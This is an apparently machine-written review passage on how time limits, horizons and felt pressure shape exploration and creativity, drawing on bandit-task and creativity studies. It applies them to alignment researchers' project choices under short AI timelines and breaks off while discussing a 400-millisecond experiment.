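# Deadline Pressure, Exploration and Creative Problem Solving, and What They Suggest About Research Under Short AI Timelines

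## Four kinds of time limit, and what counts as exploration

Psychologists, economists and organisational researchers have studied whether people search less widely and less inventively once they believe that little time is left. They have timed people's choices in laboratories, followed employees through busy weeks and traced how scientists pick their topics. The common expectation is that people short of time narrow their attention, stay with what they know and have fewer original ideas. If that holds for researchers too, it matters most in a field whose members think they have only a few years to do their work.

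Some people in alignment research think so. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A research direction is a line of work, with its own question and methods, that a person or team follows over several projects. In interpretability, for instance, researchers ask which computations inside a neural network produce its answers. One project might build a tool for finding those computations, and the next might try the tool on a larger model.

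### What "deadline pressure" runs together

"Deadline pressure" can refer to at least four things: the seconds a person has for one decision, the due date on a task, the feeling of being short of time, and a short horizon. These often occur together, but not always, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

Some time limits leave people only seconds or less for each decision, as when a diner orders while the waiter stands at the table, or a scientist who has just given a talk decides how to answer a hostile question. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with this kind of limit, in which 99 people chose repeatedly among four options with unknown payoffs. In some rounds they could take as long as they liked over each choice. In others they had 400 milliseconds, and earned nothing if they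 took longer. Every round had 20 choices, so the limit reduced the time to think without reducing the number of chances to use what they learned.

A due date limits the time for a whole task and lets the person decide how to divide it. Tax returns and conference papers both have due dates, and researchers finishing a conference paper must decide which analyses are still worth running. Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) studied a small version of this in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*. They gave 109 final-year medical students, physicians and nurses 16 clinical questions and a search engine for the medical literature. The search stopped after three, six or nine minutes, with a countdown on the screen. Participants could spend the time on one article or skim several, a choice about how to search that nobody can make in 400 milliseconds. They answered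 41% of the questions correctly under high time pressure and 65% under low.

Both of these are time limits in the strict sense: someone outside caps the time for a decision or a task. Felt time pressure is a person's sense of having too little time for what they must do. A parent can feel it on a school morning with half an hour to spare, and a doctoral student can feel it through a year with no deadlines. People can also have a deadline and not feel pressed by it. Van der Vegt and colleagues adopted this distinction from earlier work and asked participants, after each question, whether they had had enough time and how much stress the lack of it had caused. *Development and Evaluation of the Chronic Time Pressure Inventory* further separates time shortage, a fairly unemotional judgement that there is not enough time, from being rushed, which brings worry and frustration.

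Perceived time pressure depends on how much time a task requires as well as how much is available. Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015), in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, told participants only these two times and had them rate how much pressure they would feel. They compared three formulas for predicting the ratings: the ratio of the two times, the difference between them, and a relative difference. The relative difference fitted best, both for the group and for individuals.

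The horizon is how long, or for how many further choices, a person can still use what they learn now. Someone who finds a good restaurant on the first evening of a holiday may eat there ten times, but someone who finds it on the last evening can eat there only once. A scientist with two months left on a contract has a short horizon for learning a new laboratory technique, even on an afternoon with nothing due. *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014) varied the horizon by having participants play games with either a single choice or six in a row. In most theories, having more choices ahead raises the value of trying something unfamiliar.

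### A short AI timeline as a belief about the horizon

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of how long it will take AI to reach some very high level of ability, and it is short if that is a few years. It is primarily a belief about the horizon, but a much vaguer one than players have in a laboratory game, where someone with six choices knows there are six. An alignment researcher might think there is a one-in-four chance that such AI arrives within three years and a one-in-four chance that it takes more than fifteen, and has to pick a project that makes sense across that range. It is also unclear how much of today's research would stop being useful once such AI arrives, since people (or AI systems) might continue to build on it.

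A belief that little time is left may or may not come with the other three kinds of limit. A team that expects little time might set itself quarterly due dates, and one of its members might feel rushed every day. Another researcher with the same timeline might take a month to choose a question and then work on it unhurriedly for three years. If the finding of Ordóñez and colleagues carries over from single tasks to whole careers, researchers' estimates of the work needed should affect how pressed they feel as much as their timelines do. Suppose two people expect very capable AI in five years. The one who thinks alignment needs four years of work should feel far less pressed than the one who thinks it needs thirty.

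So the results of an experiment with a 400-millisecond limit can't be assumed to apply to short timelines. They apply to alignment researchers only to the extent that short timelines lead to hurried decisions, or that hurry and a short horizon change behaviour in the same way.

### Exploration and exploitation

The usual starting point for defining exploration and exploitation is March (1991), *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. March put search, experimentation, play and discovery under exploration, and refinement, efficiency and execution under exploitation. The returns from exploration are less certain and come later, which March illustrated by comparing basic research with product development.

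That list is too broad to measure, so experimenters use a narrower definition. Exploration is trying an option whose value is uncertain, partly to learn about it. Exploitation is choosing the option that looks best given what is already known. Exploration has to include the aim of learning, since people sometimes pick an uncertain option simply because they enjoy a gamble.

Exploration can be directed or random. In directed exploration, a person deliberately chooses the option they know least about. For example, a biologist who has used two methods for years tries a third because they have never used it. In random exploration, a person's choices vary without aiming at the most informative option. The biologist's choice of method varies a little from month to month, and occasionally they try something new. Wu and colleagues point out that directed exploration may take more thought, since it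 requires keeping track of how uncertain each option is, so there is reason to expect that a shortage of thinking time would affect the two differently.

Experimenters can separate them with a game of two slot machines that pay out different amounts on average. The experimenters dictate the first four plays, so the player sees either one payout from one machine and three from the other, or two from each. The player then chooses freely, either once or six times, and the experimenters look at the first free choice.

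- Directed exploration is the increase in choosing the less-seen machine when six choices lie ahead instead of one.
- Random exploration is the increase in choosing the machine with the lower average, in games where the player has seen each machine twice.

With one choice left, information has no further use, so a player who still prefers the less-seen machine must have some other reason, such as a taste for risk. Both measures therefore use the increase from the short game to the long one, which removes the effect of that preference.

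Some experiments are less careful. Wu and colleagues report that time pressure raises exploration in some studies and lowers it in others. Part of the disagreement may come from how studies measure exploration. If a study counts every choice of an inferior option as exploration, people who are merely hurried and careless will seem to be exploring.

More exploration is not always better. An organisation that only exploits can get stuck with a second-rate practice, but March thought that one that only explores ends up with "too many undeveloped new ideas and too little distinctive competence". The equivalent in research is churn, which means switching directions frequently before any has had a fair test. Churn and wide search can look the same from outside. A scientist who has worked on five topics in four years may have learned something from each or may have abandoned all of them too early.

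### How researchers measure inventiveness

Psychologists who study creativity rely heavily on divergent thinking tests, in which people come up with many ideas and are scored on the number, variety and originality of those ideas. The standard example is listing uses for a brick. *Characterizing Creative Thinking and Creative Achievements* describes a version in which people had three minutes per object. Trained coders counted the distinct ideas, counted the categories they fell into (building with a brick is one category, throwing it another) and rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5.

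Several studies have found moderate to large correlations between scores on such tests and creative achievement in the arts and sciences, according to *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*. *Development and validation of the creative personality and thinking styles scale* is more cautious, arguing that the tests capture one aspect of creative potential and do not measure creativity comprehensively. The tests usually last two or three minutes, so nearly all scores on them already come from people working against a clock. An experiment that shortens the time therefore compares a tight limit with a looser one.

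People usually solve an insight problem by seeing it in a new way rather than by working step by step. In the best-known example, the nine-dots problem, the solver must join nine dots set out in a square with four straight lines, without lifting the pencil. This requires running some of the lines beyond the square, which most people don't consider at first. *Does Physical Interaction with Insight Problems Really Affect the Solution Rate?* compares ordinary analytical problems to a labyrinth, where the solver explores paths and backs out of dead ends. In an insight problem, the solver has misread the task and makes no progress until they reorganise how they see it. Some psychologists doubt that the two kinds of thinking differ, as *The irreconcilability of insight* notes. Insight problems at least come closer than brick lists to testing something researchers need to do, which is notice that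 they have framed a question wrongly. But scientists, unlike the person who wrote a puzzle, can't be sure their problem has an answer.

Studies of real jobs mostly measure creativity by having a supervisor or the employee score statements about how creative the employee is. The meaning of the score depends on the statements. The six-item scale in *The Effect of Downward Social Comparison on Creativity in Organizational Teams* covers both suggesting radically new ways of working and being good at adapting existing ideas. Someone who only improves familiar methods could therefore score quite well, though most of what they do is exploitation. Supervisors may also overlook creative work by people who do not advertise it, although *Servant Leadership and Creativity* also cites studies in which their ratings largely agreed with employees' own. Counts of patents, technical reports and suggestions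 do not rely on anyone's opinion of the employee, but they omit ideas that nobody wrote down.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show when exploring would be worthwhile under stated assumptions, though people may not behave that way. Laboratory experiments that assign time limits at random can show cause and effect, but their tasks mostly last minutes and matter little to the participants. Scarcity studies test for a proposed "scarcity mindset", in which lacking a resource draws attention to it and away from other things. Replications repeat those studies to see which results hold up. Workplace studies can show how pressure and creativity go together in real jobs, but usually not which causes which.

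Some workplace studies use diaries to follow the same employees from day to day, so they can compare a person's days with each other, while a one-off survey can only compare people. People with more pressured jobs may be more creative than their colleagues, perhaps because managers give the hardest work to the most inventive staff, even if each of them is less creative on their own most pressured days. *Exploring the ambivalence of time pressure in daily working life* reports that relationships between job stressors and work outcomes can differ in this way, depending on whether one compares people or days.

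Data on scientists' careers and grants come closest to research under short AI timelines because they cover actual research over years, but scientists with short grants may differ from those with long ones in many other ways. Alignment researchers' own accounts can show the reasons they give for their choices, but other factors may also have influenced them.

### Reading effect sizes

Two numbers carry most of the results in this literature. The standardised difference, d, compares the averages of two groups:

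d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. Suppose that people with plenty of time list 12 uses for a brick on average, people with little time list 10, and the standard deviation is 4 in both groups. Then d is (12 − 10)/4, or 0.5. *Not normal* expresses d more intuitively as the chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the lower-scoring one. For bell-shaped scores, a d of 0.5 makes that chance about 64%, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The groups overlap a great deal, so a person with little time will often list more uses than a person with plenty.

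Some studies report g, which is d with a small correction for sample size. With 20 people in total, a d of 0.50 becomes a g of 0.48, and with a few hundred people the two are nearly identical.

The correlation, r, describes how closely two measures go together across people. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021) pooled 30 studies in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* and found an r of .16 between intelligence scores and creative achievement. If both measures followed bell curves, someone in the top half for intelligence would have about a 55% chance of being in the top half for achievement. The tendency is real but too weak to predict well what any one person will do.

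Statistical significance, unlike either number, concerns how easily chance alone could have produced a result. With a large enough sample, even a trivial difference becomes significant. By convention, many researchers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, with .1, .3 and .5 as the matching values of r. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* recommends comparing an effect with others in the literature instead. By that comparison, a correlation of −.16 between time pressure and creativity at work would be about as strong as the link between intelligence and creative achievement, but in the opposite direction.

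## Theories of why short time changes how people search

People with little time have a good reason to explore less. Psychologists have also proposed that pressure changes what people notice, how long they deliberate, or how firmly they hold on to a first answer. We would expect people to try fewer new directions under either kind of explanation, so to tell them apart, it helps to first work out how much less a perfect reasoner would explore.

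### The calculation for a perfect reasoner

Suppose a researcher has a familiar direction that yields one unit of useful results a month. A new direction has a chance p of yielding two units a month, but finding out takes two months of testing, which yield nothing. After testing, the researcher moves to the new direction if it is good and otherwise goes back to the familiar one.

With T months left, staying with the familiar direction yields T units. Testing leaves T − 2 productive months, each worth 1 + p on average, so testing pays if

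(T − 2)(1 + p) > T, or equivalently p > 2/(T − 2).

| Months left (T) | Units from staying | Average units from testing, if p = 0.25 | Chance p at which testing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 25 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 12 | 12.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

A failed test loses two units however much time is left. A successful one gains T − 4 units, where T is the number of months left, so it gains 18 units at 22 months but only 2 at six. At four months, even a direction that is certain to be good only breaks even, so testing cannot produce a net gain. A calm person with perfect judgement would therefore turn down many projects at six months that they would have taken up at 22.

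Katehakis (2003) analysed a more realistic version of the problem, a choice between one known and one unknown option over a limited number of trials (the horizon). The payoffs are random, so each trial gives only partial information. The best policies approach simple rules when the horizon is long. According to *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions…*, no brain can choose perfectly, because that would require averaging over every possible future up to the horizon. People have to approximate, so their choices will depart somewhat from the ideal even without time pressure.

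### When the horizon is uncertain or keeps changing

Few people know exactly how many months they have. Suppose the researcher thinks T is equally likely to be 4 or 20 months and won't find out which until the time is up. Testing yields 2(1 + p) in the short case and 18(1 + p) in the long one, an average of 10(1 + p), while staying yields an average of 12. Testing is better on average if p is above 0.2, the same threshold as for someone who knows they have 12 months.

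Someone who plans only for the four-month case will never explore, however promising the new direction. That is a mistake if results matter equally in both cases. It is also easy to make, because people can start treating "we may have only four months" as "we have four months" without deciding to.

Results might matter more in the short case, as some alignment researchers argue about short AI timelines. If they count three times as much there, testing is worth 3 × 2(1 + p) + 18(1 + p), or 24(1 + p), and staying is worth 3 × 4 + 20, or 32. The break-even chance rises to one third, the same as for someone with eight months left. The researcher should still run a test if its chance of success is higher than that.

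A wide spread of possible horizons can even favour exploring. If T is equally likely to be 1 or 23, the average is still 12, but the break-even chance falls to one seventh, because a researcher who runs out of time after one month of testing has lost only one unit.

A researcher may also have to drop a project midway on learning that less time remains than expected. Suppose a project has p = 0.25 and 12 months left, which makes it just worth starting. After one month of testing, only one more is needed, and if the horizon hasn't changed, 11 months remain. The break-even chance has dropped to 1/(11 − 1), or 0.1, so the researcher should carry on. If they learn at that point that only four months remain, the break-even chance is instead 1/(4 − 1), or one third. That is above 0.25, so they should drop the project, having lost a month and learned nothing about whether the direction was any good.

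If forecasts swing back and forth, researchers can keep starting tests and abandoning them. Suppose each new direction has p = 0.25 and the forecast alternates monthly between 12 months left and four. The researcher starts a test when the forecast is long and drops it a month later when the forecast shortens. After six months they have started three tests, finished none and produced three units, where the familiar direction would have given six. Yet each choice was the best one given the forecast at the time. The example assumes that a half-finished test is worthless later, either because the researcher starts on a different direction each time or because the old set-up is out of date. If the first month's work keeps its value, they can return to the same project when the forecast lengthens and finish it.

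A perfect reasoner would also plan for new information about the horizon. Suppose the researcher who thinks T is 4 or 20 will learn which it is in a month. With p = 0.25, starting the test now yields 12.75 units on average, and never testing yields 12. Spending one more month on the familiar direction and then deciding yields about 13.1. So when information about the horizon is due soon, a short wait can be better than either testing immediately or never testing.

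Perfect reasoners can't expect their forecasts to move in a particular direction, because they would already have made the change. If someone's forecasts keep returning to where they began, they are probably overreacting to each piece of news, although an unlucky run of news could also push a well-judged forecast up and down several times. If they are overreacting, their switching between projects comes from poor forecasting, even if each choice of project follows sensibly from the forecast.

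### What the model leaves out

The thresholds depend on the invented numbers. If a good new direction produced five units a month instead of two, testing with four months left would be worthwhile at any p above 0.25. If the familiar direction had slowed to half a unit a month, the p needed to justify testing with six months left would fall from one half to one sixth. A short horizon is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid slow tests of modest improvements than to avoid quick tests of something that might be far better.

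The model also represents exploration as a single test with a clear answer. In practice, a test may leave the question open, and the researcher's p is a guess. Much exploration has no definite end. *The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma* opens with a scientist who has to divide time between reading other people's work and doing their own, a choice that comes up every week.

The model also leaves out who benefits and when. The researcher in the example doesn't count the two months that a negative result can save each colleague. A field can have some people test new directions while others continue with familiar ones, so the best choice for one person depends on what the rest are doing. In the model, a unit next month is worth the same as a unit in two years. An impatient person gives less weight to the months after the test, which has much the same effect as a shorter horizon. Consistent with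 this, *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* links how steeply people discount later rewards to how much they deliberately seek out the unknown.

### Narrowed attention

The oldest of the main psychological accounts concerns emotion in general rather than time pressure. In *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, Easterbrook (1959) reviewed about 60 earlier studies, on subjects ranging from hungry rats to people copy-typing. Easterbrook claimed that strong arousal reduces the range of cues (pieces of information) that a person or animal uses, starting with those least central to the task. In some of the experiments, people followed a moving target while watching for signals elsewhere. Under high arousal, they did better on the target and worse on the signals. Easterbrook took this to mean that their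 total capacity had stayed the same and only its distribution had changed.

This narrowing of attention helps when a person needs only the central cues. A scientist running a planned analysis, for example, may finish it faster and with fewer distractions. But they may also miss peripheral cues, such as an odd reading on an instrument they had not planned to watch, and these sometimes lead to better questions. The theory applies to time pressure only when the pressure makes people anxious or excited, so it predicts no narrowing in someone who calmly accepts that they have two months left.

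In *Time Pressure and Team Performance* (2004), Karau and Kelly restated their 1992 attentional focus model of group work. According to the model, as time gets short, group members put more of their attention and effort into whatever seems most relevant to finishing the task. Up to a point, this improves their work because they ignore distractions and chat less. Beyond that point, it harms their work because they miss important information or stop the conversations that kept them coordinated. Performance therefore follows an inverted U as time pressure increases.

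Karau and Kelly found this pattern in 1992 by varying the time allowed, but less time also makes a task harder. In *Time Pressure, Performance, and Awareness of Group Members in Co-acting Groups*, Baumann (1998) gave everyone the same time and varied the amount of work instead. People sat in groups of three and solved anagrams separately. Each person was given 75%, 100% or 150% of the number that an average person had finished in a pilot study. Those given 100% solved the highest proportion, even after Baumann adjusted for how hard people found the task and how hard they tried. People under more pressure also remembered less about what the others in their group looked like, but they guessed the others' scores no less accurately. They seem to have ignored what was irrelevant and kept attending to what Baumann had told them to.

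The people in these groups worked separately, so poor coordination can't explain the fall at high pressure. The scores are still hard to interpret, because people given 50% more anagrams than the average person can finish will tend to leave some unsolved. Baumann used practice-round scores to correct for this, but the correction may be incomplete.

Narrowing should do the most harm to a group that starts with the wrong idea, and one test of the model fits this. In *Group interaction and group decision-making*, groups had to choose a drug. Their combined information favoured one drug, but each member's initial information pointed to another, either mildly or strongly. Time pressure led to worse decisions only when the initial information pointed strongly to the wrong drug. If the same holds in research, hurry is most dangerous in a field whose members all share a mistaken assumption, and they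 would find it hard to notice the mistake.

Researchers have drawn quite different predictions from the attentional focus model. *A New Perspective on Time Pressure and Creativity* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to where employees look for knowledge. The researchers predicted that as pressure rises, people would look outside the organisation less, because doing so takes a long time and may turn up nothing useful, and would therefore have fewer radically new ideas. Asking colleagues is quicker and more likely to help with the task at hand, so they expected it to peak at moderate pressure, along with small improvements to existing methods.

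Song, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *The nonlinear effect of time pressure on innovation performance*, started from the same model but expected a J-shaped effect. They predicted that low pressure would have little effect, while medium and high pressure would increase innovation because people would give a problem their full attention and process it more deeply. Because the model can support both a fall and a rise in innovation, it is better at explaining results afterwards than at predicting them. To make predictions with it, researchers need to specify in advance which information counts as relevant and how much pressure is too much.

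### Speeding up, filtering and changing strategy

People can also respond to a time limit by changing how they decide, and some of those changes are improvements. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) began *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* with a computer simulation of ten rules for choosing among options. The most thorough rule is to weigh every feature of every option and add up the results. A simpler one, elimination by aspects, is to take the most important feature, discard every option that falls below a cutoff on it, and then do the same with the next feature. House hunters do something similar when they rule out everything above a certain price before looking at the number of bedrooms.

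Payne and colleagues broke each rule into small steps, such as reading a number or comparing two, and simulated a time limit by capping the number of steps. On their accuracy scale, choosing at random scored 0 and the thorough rule with unlimited time scored 1. In one type of problem, the tightest cap lowered the thorough rule's accuracy from 1 to about 0.2, but lowered that of elimination by aspects only from 0.69 to 0.56. The thorough rule did badly because it ran out of time before reaching some of the options, and it was usually better to look quickly at all the options than carefully at a few.

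This complicates the idea that people short of time should narrow their search, because they can also save time by learning less about each option while still considering all of them. By this logic, a researcher with an afternoon to choose among eight directions would do better to compare all eight on the one or two things that matter most than to study three closely.

To see what people do, Payne and colleagues had 16 undergraduates choose among sets of four gambles for real money. The payoffs and probabilities sat behind boxes on a screen, and a box opened only while the mouse pointer was on it, so the computer recorded what each person looked at and for how long. In half the problems there was a 15-second limit. The students made three changes under the limit:

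- They worked faster, spending 0.49 seconds on each item instead of 0.67.
- They filtered, opening 17 boxes instead of 35 and giving slightly more of their time to the likeliest outcome (40% instead of 37%).
- They moved somewhat towards comparing all the gambles on one outcome at a time, as elimination by aspects does, although this shift was small and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

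Ten other students who had 25 seconds also sped up and filtered a little, but they did not change strategy. Payne and colleagues suggested that people speed up first, then filter, and change strategy only when the first two are not enough. That is a reasonable guess from two small groups, but no student in either experiment worked under more than one time limit.

The 15-second limit reduced accuracy from 0.62 to 0.48 on average. Nearly all of the loss came in the first 20 of the 40 problems, and by the second half the students had learned to do about as well with the limit as without it. This is encouraging, but they had many similar problems to practise on and no reason to question whether the options on the screen were the right ones. A researcher, by contrast, may choose a direction only a few times in a career and wait years to find out whether the choice was good.

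### Settling early and falling back on habit

Time pressure may also make people stop considering alternatives. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, called this "epistemic freezing", in which a person becomes less aware of other plausible explanations and of evidence against the judgement they have made. They looked for it among 200 high-school students and 144 trainee teachers in Israel's two main Jewish communities, using three common biases: giving too much weight to what one hears first about someone, judging individuals by ethnic stereotypes, and staying too close to the number one starts from. They expected time pressure to strengthen all three biases, and fear of being judged and found wrong to weaken them.

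A 1985 follow-up, *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, confirmed the idea for first impressions in three further experiments, one of which used time pressure. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) built a general theory around the need for closure, a desire for a definite answer to a question. This need varies from person to person and with the situation. People with a strong need for closure "seize" on an answer quickly and then "freeze", holding on to it as long as they can.

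Freezing is almost the opposite of the churn in the horizon example. A researcher who seizes on a direction in the first week and freezes will switch too rarely, while one who follows every change in the forecast will switch too often. Short time could plausibly push some people toward freezing and others toward churn, so we could not tell which problem a field has by counting how often its researchers change direction. The work on fear of error also suggests that asking researchers to defend their choices might reduce freezing, because people who expect to do so should keep alternatives in mind for longer.

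Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed a broader theory, covering individuals, groups and organisations, in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They argued that under threat, people take in less information through fewer channels, and control becomes concentrated in fewer people. Both effects push them towards the response they know best. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company that was cutting jobs, explain that a threat here means an external event that people expect to harm their vital interests. A grant that is about to run out could qualify, as could a belief that dangerous AI is close, but a routine due date probably doesn't.

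Staw and colleagues thought rigidity could be useful when conditions change gradually, because a response that worked before may still be the right one, and reusing it saves time. They thought it was harmful when conditions change so much that past experience no longer applies. They also expected a threatened group to unite behind its leaders and play down dissent if members blame an outside cause and think they can win. They expected cohesion to fall and dissent to grow if members blame their own failings or expect to lose.

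The theory came from a review of existing research, and much of the evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. More than forty years after the theory was published, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers often invoked it without keeping to its assumptions and had done little to develop it. The paper called for clearer answers on which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions. For now, the theory is a plausible account of what a frightened research team might do, but it is imprecise about when.

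### Why pressure might help

Activation theory holds that some pressure helps, because people work best at an intermediate level of stimulation. With too little pressure they drift, and with too much they are overwhelmed. Like the attentional focus model, the theory predicts that performance follows an inverted U as pressure rises, but it attributes the benefit of moderate pressure to energy and engagement, while the attentional focus model attributes it to ignoring distractions. Researchers could test between the two by checking whether people under moderate pressure overlook things at the edge of the task, which the attentional focus model predicts and activation theory gives no reason to expect.

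Another view is that the effect depends on whether a person sees the pressure as a challenge or as a hindrance to doing the job well. In *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, Maule and Summers (2016) asked experienced managers about a recent decision they had made under time pressure. The managers described six ways of adapting, and the pressure could cause positive as well as negative feelings. Two people could therefore respond to the same deadline in opposite ways, and a study that averaged their responses might find no effect. However, the managers were recalling their own decisions, and people may remember pressure as a challenge because things turned out well.

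Song and colleagues add a reason to expect more exploration under pressure. When a job demands more than people can manage with what they already know, they may look for new knowledge, for instance by asking a supervisor or taking a course. This "active learning" hypothesis predicts the opposite of threat-rigidity, in which people facing demands they can't meet fall back on what they know. Song and colleagues expect active learning to be more likely when supervisors are supportive, because people who can get help feel more in control.

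Limits can also help by directing a search. Tromp (2023) argues in *Integrated Constraints in Creativity* that creative work depends on making good use of constraints, which may exclude some possibilities or focus attention on others. Tromp distinguishes constraints on how long people search from constraints on where they search. A composer who has to write for solo cello, for example, has fewer options but may have plenty of time. Evidence that limiting the options inspires people therefore does not show that deadlines do.

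Time pressure may raise the amount people get done even if it lowers the quality of each piece of work. In their review *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity*, Moore and Tenney (2012) concluded that time pressure limits exploration and makes people rely more on well-learned strategies, gaining speed at the expense of quality. But each extra hour on a task tends to add less than the one before, so a researcher who spends two weeks on each of six cruder pilot studies may learn more than one who spends twelve weeks perfecting a single pilot.

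### Telling sensible adjustment from harmful narrowing

A fall in exploration when time is short fits both the horizon calculation and most of the psychological accounts, so it doesn't by itself show that the narrowing is harmful. Wu and colleagues similarly ask whether time pressure just makes people's choices noisier or whether people adapt to make the best use of limited thinking.

One theory is that people cut exploration further than their horizon warrants. In the worked example, a researcher with 12 months left should test any direction with p above 0.2. A researcher who accepts a direction with p = 0.3 at 12 months and refuses it at six is adjusting sensibly, but one who refuses it at 12 months is exploring too little. To test this theory, a study has to check whether people adjust by the right amount, as well as whether they adjust the right way. Participants in *Value-free random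 exploration is linked to impulsivity* did adjust the right way, choosing less familiar options more often when more choices lay ahead, but that alone doesn't show that they explored enough.

Experimenters can check the size of the narrowing because they set the payoffs. Nobody knows the true chance of success for a real research direction, but researchers can estimate it, along with the length of the test and the time remaining. A researcher who regularly turns down projects that are worth trying by their own estimates is either narrowing their search too far or has reasons they left out of the estimates.

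The other kind of evidence is a drop in exploration when only felt time pressure changes. An experimenter could give everyone the same number of choices and the same ample time for each, then show half of them a ticking clock or tell them that most people find the time too short. The horizon calculation gives both groups the same threshold, so it can't explain a difference in how much they explore. The experimenter doesn't need to know the right amount of exploration, but does need to give people enough time to think, because with only seconds to decide, a simpler rule may be the best one available.

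People under time pressure can also choose poorly because they take too much care, not just because they narrow their search. *When time is money* (1996) studied choices in which delay reduced what people could earn. People mostly adapted well, but under that pressure, those told to aim for accuracy had lower expected earnings than those told to save effort. A researcher who has six months left and spends four of them choosing a project makes the same mistake.

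Which tests people drop, as well as how many, can help show why they are exploring less. If a test takes m months and T months are left, the break-even chance in the worked example is m/(T − m). A one-month test with six months left has the same threshold, 0.2, as a two-month test with 12 months left. Someone adjusting sensibly to a shorter horizon should therefore drop the slow tests first and keep many of the quick ones. Someone whose attention has narrowed or whose judgement has frozen is likely to drop the quick tests too, because they have stopped looking for alternatives.

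## Experiments on exploration when time is short

Most laboratory research on exploration uses bandit tasks, named after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. A player chooses repeatedly among a few options without knowing how much each one pays on average. The player can learn about an option only by choosing it, which means giving up whatever another option would have paid.

Experimenters can make time short in a bandit task by allowing fewer choices or less time for each choice. Both reduce directed exploration, but they affect the consistency of people's choices differently.

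### Fewer choices ahead

The horizon task is the game with two slot machines described earlier, in which people get either one free choice or six. In the original experiment, reported in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, people sought more information and chose more variably with six choices than with one.

In *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*, Krueger, Wilson and Cohen (2017) repeated the experiment and added games in which players lost points instead of winning them. They recruited 39 people in and around Princeton and dropped five who did no better than chance. The other 34 each played 320 games. Each machine's payouts had a standard deviation of 8 points, and the two machines' averages differed by 4 to 30 points, so the first few payouts could easily mislead a player about which machine was better.

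The researchers analysed only the first free choice in each game. After that, players tend to favour the machine that seems better and so learn more about it, which makes it hard to tell whether they are choosing a machine for its high payoff or to gain new information.

With six choices ahead, players picked the less-seen machine more often (directed exploration). When they had seen both machines equally, they also picked the one with the lower average more often (random exploration). The published statistics imply a d of about 0.5 for the increase in directed exploration and about 1.3 for the increase in random exploration. Each person played both kinds of game, so d is the average change within a person divided by the standard deviation of those changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 70% of people would do more directed exploration in the long games, and about 90% would do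 more random exploration.

Choosing the worse-looking machine can make sense with five more choices to come, because a mistake does little harm and the choice may reveal that first impressions were wrong. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) notes that random exploration can come close to the best possible performance if people do it well. The players in the 2017 experiment fell well short of that, although they improved over a long game.

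People therefore explore less when they have fewer choices left, as they should according to the horizon calculation, and their choices become more consistent. If a short AI timeline affected researchers only by shortening their horizon, we would expect them to stay with familiar directions rather than jump between new ones, at least while their timelines stayed the same.

### Less time for each choice

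Wu and colleagues shortened the thinking time instead, in the experiment with the 400-millisecond limit described earlier. The 99 participants each played 20 rounds with the limit and 20 without, and knew before each round whether the limit applied. Those who took too long missed the payoff and saw it crossed out, along with a sad face. The task took about 13 minutes and paid $3 plus a bonus of up to $4.

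The rounds used four sets of payoffs. In one set, all four options had the same average but some varied much more than others, so a preference for the variable ones couldn't come from their average payoff. Another set had two good options and two bad ones, with a steady and a variable version of each. In the other two sets the averages differed, with all payoffs steady in one set and all variable in the other. The researchers also added a different amount to the payoffs in each round and gave each round its own invented currency, so players could not recognise the best option by its payoff.

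Under the time limit, people earned less and spread their choices less evenly across the four options. They also repeated their previous choice more often, with an odds ratio of 1.40. Someone who repeats half of their choices with unlimited time would repeat about 58% under the limit. With unlimited time, people were more likely to repeat a choice that had just paid well. The last payoff influenced them less under the limit, so they more often stayed with a poor option.

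When all four options paid the same on average, unlimited time raised the odds of choosing the most variable one to 1.44 times the odds under the time limit. The time limit's overall effect on choices between the steady and variable versions of a good option was unclear, but people with unlimited time increasingly favoured the variable version as the session went on.

These effects were modest. *Under pressure* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), an earlier analysis of the same data, reported effect sizes of d = 0.3 for earnings and d = 0.4 for the variety of choices. If the changes in earnings followed a bell curve, nearly four in ten people would have earned at least as much with the time limit as without it.

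To find out what lay behind the choices, the 2022 analysis used a model of a player who keeps a running estimate of each option's payoff and of how uncertain that estimate is. The player is more likely to choose an option with a higher score:

score = α × (estimated payoff + β × uncertainty) + γ (only for the option chosen last time)

The uncertainty bonus, β, measures directed exploration. A lower α means that choices depend less on payoff and uncertainty. The parameter γ is the tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its payoff.

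| | Unlimited time | 400-millisecond limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty bonus (β) | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity to payoff and uncertainty (α) | 9.21 | 7.31 |
| Pull towards repeating (γ) | 1.58 | 1.91 |

Payoffs and uncertainty both ranged from 0 to 1 in the model, so a bonus of 0.26 made the most uncertain option as attractive as a fully known one that paid 0.26 more. With unlimited time, people tended to try unfamiliar options around the third choice of a round and then explore less. Under the time limit, this early exploration almost disappeared.

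By the usual definition, a lower α means more random exploration, which seems odd here because people's choices had become less varied. Wu and colleagues explain the mismatch by pointing out that people kept repeating low-paying choices. Someone who keeps pressing a key that pays badly is ignoring payoffs, but is also learning nothing about the other keys.
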